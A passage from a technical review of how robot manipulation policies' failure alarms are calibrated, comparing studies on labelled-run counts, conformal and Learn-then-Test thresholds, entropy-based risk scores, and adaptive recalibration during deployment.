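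| Study | Labelled runs for calibration | What the runs set |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, Cai and colleagues, surgical robot | 19 successes per task | One alarm threshold |
| VLAConf | 50 per group of tasks | Two numbers of a probability curve |
| Rajaprakash and colleagues, real robot | About 70 per policy | An alarm threshold that varies during the run |
| Zollo and Zemel | 100 per setting | 14 numbers of a probability curve |
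| Podolinsky and colleagues, simulation | 158 to 209 | One alarm threshold with limits on false alarms and misses |
| Tang and colleagues | 250 per group of tasks | Nine settings of a score and one alarm threshold |
| *EqC* | 1,203 | One alarm threshold and the number of high scores in a row that trigger it |

Only VLAConf and Zollo and Zemel's paper used their labels to fit probabilities. The figures also exclude labels used to build the score. Podolinsky and colleagues, for example, trained their predictor on about six and a half times as many labelled runs as they kept for the threshold.

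### What a large calibration set buys

More runs make an alarm threshold more precise. If a threshold's true false-alarm rate is 10%, the observed rate has a standard error of 7 percentage points with 19 successes, 3.4 points with 80, and 1 point with 850. The 1,203 runs in *EqC* contained roughly 850 successes, judging by the policy's success rates.

The policy in that study has an energy function, which gives every possible action chunk a number. It starts from random noise and improves the chunk in ten steps, each in the direction that raises the energy fastest. Training on demonstrations determines how much energy the policy should still have to gain at each stage. The risk score is the average gap between that amount and the actual one:

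u = (1/K) Σ |(E_final − Eₖ) / D − C(τₖ)|

K is the number of steps, Eₖ is the energy before step k, and D is the squared distance between the initial noise and the final chunk. τₖ measures the chunk's progress, and C(τₖ) is the remaining gain expected from training. Computing u requires no outcomes.

The team used the outcomes of 10% of the simulated runs to choose the threshold, aiming for a false-alarm rate of about 10%. On the other 90%, the alarm detected 78% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 8.5%. The score's AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.89 for Diff-DAgger's training-loss score on the same policy. But the calibration and test runs came from the same eight conditions in the same proportions, so this result doesn't show whether the threshold would still work if the conditions or their proportions changed.

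The evidence of reuse on a real robot is weaker. The team kept the same threshold for two tasks, stacking blocks and folding a garment, and through each round of retraining. When the alarm sounded, an expert took over and the policy learned from the rescue. Success rose from 0% to 97% after 30 rescues in stacking, and from 30% to 98% after 12 in folding. When a skilled operator decided when to step in instead, the policies reached 58% in stacking and 55% in folding. The threshold was useful for choosing what to teach the robot, but the team did not report its false-alarm rate in these trials.

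### Varying the number of labels

Few researchers have varied the number of labels while keeping everything else fixed. Ma and colleagues did so for FailureSpot, which learns first from labels computed from the policy's movements and then from human labels. They varied the share of runs with human labels from 0% to 20%, and the share used in the first stage from 20% to 80%. Increasing either share improved the ranking on new tasks, but adding human labels helped much more. Human labels take a lot of work, because a person has to go through each run frame by frame to find when it went wrong.

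Which runs people labelled also mattered. The table gives the AUROC for whole runs, averaged over training and new tasks, when people labelled 15% of the runs from three tasks (about 22 runs).

| Policy | No human labels | Randomly chosen runs | Runs the detector was least sure about |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| π0-FAST | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| OpenVLA | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

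About 22 labelled runs gave a fairly good ranking for two policies, but the detector for OpenVLA still did no better than chance. For π0, a detector trained on the same number of labels without the first stage reached only 0.61. The unlabelled runs therefore helped, even though a detector trained on them alone did worse than chance.

Labelling the most uncertain runs is a sensible way to learn a ranking, but the sample is unrepresentative and may contain a far higher proportion of failures than the robot's ordinary work, so an engineer who wants failure probabilities would also need to label some randomly chosen runs.

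### Why average entropy fails, and how labels improved it

Tang and colleagues used labels to find settings that make a score rank runs better. For each step t, they computed the entropy H(t, d) of OpenVLA's token probabilities for each of the seven numbers d in an action. A common risk score averages this entropy over all seven numbers and all steps. On LIBERO's ten long tasks, that score had an AUROC of 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

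They blame the averaging. Suppose a failed run of 500 steps has an entropy of 1 except for 50 steps at 3, when the robot fumbles its grasp. A successful run has an entropy of 1.3 throughout because of small, harmless adjustments. The failed run averages only 1.2, so the successful run looks riskier.

Their score differs from the plain average in three ways:

1. It averages entropy over a sliding window of w steps and takes the highest window in the run. With a 50-step window, the two runs in the example score 3 and 1.3.
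2. It gives more weight to entropy when the robot reverses direction. If a number in the action changes sign from one step to the next, its entropy is multiplied by 0.9, and otherwise by 0.1. The idea is that a robot about to fail often shakes or hesitates.
3. It gives each of the seven numbers its own weight between 1 and 10, because uncertainty about the gripper may matter more than uncertainty about a rotation.

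The complete score is

S = max over windows of (1/w) Σₜ Σ_d β_d × r(t, d) × H(t, d)

where β_d is the weight of number d and r(t, d) is the reversal weight. A search program tries different values for w, the reversal weight and the seven β's, and keeps the combination with the highest AUROC on labelled runs. Tang and colleagues had 500 runs for each of four groups of LIBERO tasks. They used half for this search and half for testing.

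| Tasks | Plain average | Window | Window and reversals | All nine settings tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different layouts | 0.845 | 0.908 | 0.919 | 0.936 |
| Different objects | 0.542 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.793 |
| Different goals | 0.641 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.811 |
| Long tasks | 0.468 | 0.699 | 0.738 | 0.838 |

The window accounts for most of the gain in every group, but its length matters. Taking the single highest entropy in a run did worse than the plain average; successful runs also have brief spikes. On the long tasks, windows of about 50 to 90 steps (2.5 to 4.5 seconds) worked best.

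The tuned weights helped a lot on the long tasks but hurt in the group with different goals, which suggests that even 250 labelled runs can be too few to tune nine settings reliably. In the group with different objects, tuning improved the ranking of runs, raising the AUROC from 0.542 to 0.793, but the alarm's accuracy fell from 74% to 69%. Always predicting success would have been about 68% accurate.

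Tang and colleagues suggest that a calibration set of about 50 runs is enough, but they report no experiment with so few. If 10 of the 50 runs were failures, an AUROC of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.09. Comparing two settings on the same runs is more precise, but most of the gains from the seven weights were only about 0.02.

### Settings tuned on other tasks

Tang and colleagues tested whether the tuning was specific to one group of tasks by applying the settings tuned on the group with different layouts, unchanged, to the other three groups. The AUROC was 0.780 with different objects, 0.819 with different goals and 0.715 on the long tasks. All three are far better than the plain average achieves, and the first two are about as good as the results of tuning on the group itself.

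However, the simpler score with only a window and reversal weights reached 0.772, 0.841 and 0.738 on the same groups. It did better than the transferred settings on two of the three, so the seven weights from another group added little or nothing.

The tuned reversal weight also varied, from 0.95 in two groups to 0.05 in the other two, where reversals therefore counted for less than steady movement. The gripper got the maximum weight of 10 in all four groups, so the evidence that it matters in general is more convincing.

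The score's ability to rank runs carried over here. Tang and colleagues did not test whether an alarm threshold set on one group would keep the same error rates on another. Their score is not expressed as a probability, so there was no probability calibration to carry over.

### An alarm threshold on new tasks

Podolinsky and colleagues tested thresholds on new tasks. Their predictor, VLA-TuG, is a small network that reads the policy's internal embeddings (latent probing). It is trained on labelled runs, with each failed run cut off when the failure becomes apparent, and is meant to raise an alarm early enough to act on.

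They set the threshold with a procedure called Learn-then-Test, which limits both false alarms and failures that get no early warning:

1. Choose a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures to detect early.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the false alarms and the late or missed failures in the calibration set.
3. Calculate how likely such good counts would be if the threshold actually broke one of the limits.
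4. Accept the threshold only if this probability is at most 0.25%. If no threshold passes, report that the limits can't be guaranteed.

The strict 0.25% accounts for searching through many thresholds. With at least 90% probability, every accepted threshold then meets both limits on runs exchangeable with the calibration runs. An ordinary conformal threshold limits only false alarms, and only on average over possible calibration sets.

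This stronger guarantee requires more labelled runs. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, Learn-then-Test needs at least 57 successful runs, even if none of them triggers an alarm. For 5% it needs at least 117, compared with 19 for a conformal threshold. With 80 successful runs and a 20% limit, Learn-then-Test allows at most 6 false alarms in the calibration set, whereas the conformal rule allows 15.

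The team tested VLA-TuG on LIBERO-X, a more varied version of LIBERO, splitting the tasks into familiar and new ones in 14 ways. At a 10% false-alarm limit, Learn-then-Test accepted no threshold in any split. At 20%, it accepted a threshold in seven of the 14 splits, with a guarantee of detecting 35% of failures early.

| Threshold | False alarms, familiar tasks | Early detections, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Early detections, new tasks |
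|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-then-Test, 20% limit | 10% | 58% | 16% | 37% |
| Conformal, 20% target | 19% | 73% | 37% | 62% |
| Conformal, 10% target | 9% | 53% | 16% | 35% |

On new tasks, the false-alarm rate stayed within the 20% limit in five of the seven accepted cases. The conformal threshold with a 20% target did so in only three of 14. Podolinsky and colleagues take this as evidence that their guarantees hold up better on new tasks. But a conformal threshold with a 10% target gave almost the same results as Learn-then-Test with a 20% limit. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from a safety margin, which an engineer could also get by choosing a stricter conformal target. Learn-then-Test's more distinctive benefit is that it indicates when there is too little data.

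The predictor's ranking also got worse on new tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues measured the share of failures detected early, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. In simulation, this average fell from about 67% on familiar tasks to between 39% and 47% on new ones.

On a real arm with eight tasks, it fell from 48% to 26% when one task was left out of training. A detector that flagged successes and failures equally often could score up to 20%. Each real-robot calibration set had only 12 to 14 successes, so even with no false alarms, Learn-then-Test could not have guaranteed a false-alarm rate below about 35%.

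By Bayes' rule, the two limits also give a minimum probability of failure after an alarm. About 58% of the calibration runs failed, so with limits of 20% and 35% the minimum is 71%. For a policy that fails in 10% of its runs, the same limits give a minimum of only 16%. The minimum usually held on new tasks too, but calculating it requires an estimate of the failure rate on those tasks, which can vary a lot between sets of tasks.

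### Calibrating on altered scenes

An engineer who knows roughly what will change can include runs with similar changes in the calibration set. Rajaprakash and colleagues started from SAFE, the failure predictor that learns from a policy's internal representations. They ran the policy again with distracting objects, cluttered backgrounds or reworded instructions, and added these runs to the data used to train the predictor and set its threshold. They then tested it under other changes, including new objects and lighting on a real arm.

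The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect alarm scores 1. The "area" summarises the trade-off between detecting failures and raising false alarms over nine threshold settings. It isn't comparable with an ordinary AUROC, because an alarm that always sounds gets 0 instead of 0.5.

| Policy | F1, SAFE | F1, SAFECAST | F1, alarm in every run | Area, SAFE | Area, SAFECAST |
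|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| π0, real arm | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four settings, although with π0 on the real arm its F1 score was still well below that of an alarm that sounds in every run. Some of the improvement may come from having more data. Adding altered runs only when setting the threshold produced much of the gain in area, and nearly all of it for π0-FAST. This is useful because setting a threshold takes fewer runs than training a predictor. A predictor trained entirely in simulation and calibrated on real altered runs also did better than one trained and calibrated on the small real data set.

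Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore exchangeability, so the conformal guarantee doesn't extend to new conditions. Even for the conditions in the calibration set, the guarantee applies to the mixture and not to each condition separately. If half the successful runs come from ordinary scenes and half from altered ones, an overall false-alarm rate of 5% could mean 1% in the ordinary scenes and 9% in the altered ones. A robot that worked only in altered scenes would then have nearly twice the intended false-alarm rate.

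### Reusing a probability scale

There is less evidence on whether probabilities carry over. VLAConf fitted a new curve for each altered benchmark, so its results don't show how well the original curve would have worked.

Under label shift, where successes and failures each keep their old scores, an engineer could reuse most of an old calibration. If the overall failure rate changes from π to π′, Bayes' rule gives

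new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

where the odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). Suppose a score meant a 30% risk when 10% of runs failed. If 40% of runs now fail, the odds are six times as high, and the same score means a 72% risk. Fifty new runs would estimate the 40% with a standard error of 7 points, which would put the risk between about 65% and 77%. The old labels would still provide the shape of the curve, and the new ones would set its level.

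The results on new tasks suggest that this assumption often fails for robots. In tests by Podolinsky and colleagues, the same conformal thresholds flagged 19% of successes on familiar tasks and 37% on new ones. The two rates should be similar if successful runs score the same on new tasks as on familiar ones.

Models that reconstruct 3D scenes from images are a parallel case. Their confidence ranks errors well but understates how large the errors are. In *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reduced the median mismatch between predicted and actual error from a factor of 2.4 to 1.35, using two constants fitted on other data sets.

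### Recalibrating while the robot works

Since robots wear out and their surroundings change, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* recommends adaptive calibration or refitting the threshold in long deployments. Adaptive conformal methods do this continuously. The version in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* changes the threshold τ after each successful run:

τ ← τ + η × (alarm − α)

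Here "alarm" is 1 if the alarm sounded and 0 if it didn't, α is the target false-alarm rate, and η sets the size of each change to the threshold. With η = 0.05 and α = 0.1, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one successful run in ten triggers an alarm.

The rule guarantees, without requiring exchangeability, that the false-alarm rate after N successes is within 21/N of the target. The gap can be up to 21 percentage points after 100 successes and about 2 points after 1,000. The guarantee applies to the rate over the whole history, so many false alarms in one period can offset few in another. It doesn't cover how many failures the alarm detects.

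In simulation, the rule worked better than this slow guarantee suggests. In the first 20 runs after a change in lighting, objects or other conditions, the false-alarm rate was 10% to 12%. But when lighting and objects changed together, the rate was 19% to 37%, depending on the group of tasks.

Moving the threshold can't repair a bad ranking, so the method also updates the score. A fixed network turns the policy's internal signals into 130 numbers, and the score is a weighted sum of them. After each run, the method refits the weights to all the outcomes so far, with a penalty for moving away from the original weights. The penalty matters most when there are few outcomes.

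The main real-robot test replayed 434 recorded runs by four VLA models. Each monitor started with 15 labelled runs of one task, ten to fit the score and five to set the threshold. The task and the policy's weights then changed without warning. These are the average AUROCs after the change:

| Monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Never updated | 0.54 |
| Refitted from scratch, starting at the change | 0.61 |
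| Retrained on all past runs every 20 runs | 0.63 |
| Updated after every run | 0.66 |

In the first ten runs after the task changed, the updated monitor and the fixed one both had an AUROC of 0.53. In runs 21 to 30, the updated monitor reached 0.71, while the fixed one had 0.51. So about 20 outcomes on the new task were enough to clearly improve the ranking. But five calibration runs were too few to set a 10% alarm threshold, so the real-robot results don't include a false-alarm rate.

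These results are only partial evidence that old labels stop being useful. The fixed monitor had an AUROC of just 0.62 on its original task, where chance is 0.5, so its performance could not fall much further. For π0, it ranked runs equally badly before and after the change. Updating the monitor also made it worse on the original task, where its AUROC averaged 0.56.

The method needs the outcome of every run, but if an alarm stops the robot, nobody learns how that run would have ended. If the robot stops at every alarm, the only successes recorded are runs without one. Each lowers the threshold by 0.005, and no false alarm is ever recorded to raise it again, so the robot would eventually stop in almost every run. To prevent this, someone would have to let some flagged runs continue or judge how the stopped runs would have ended.
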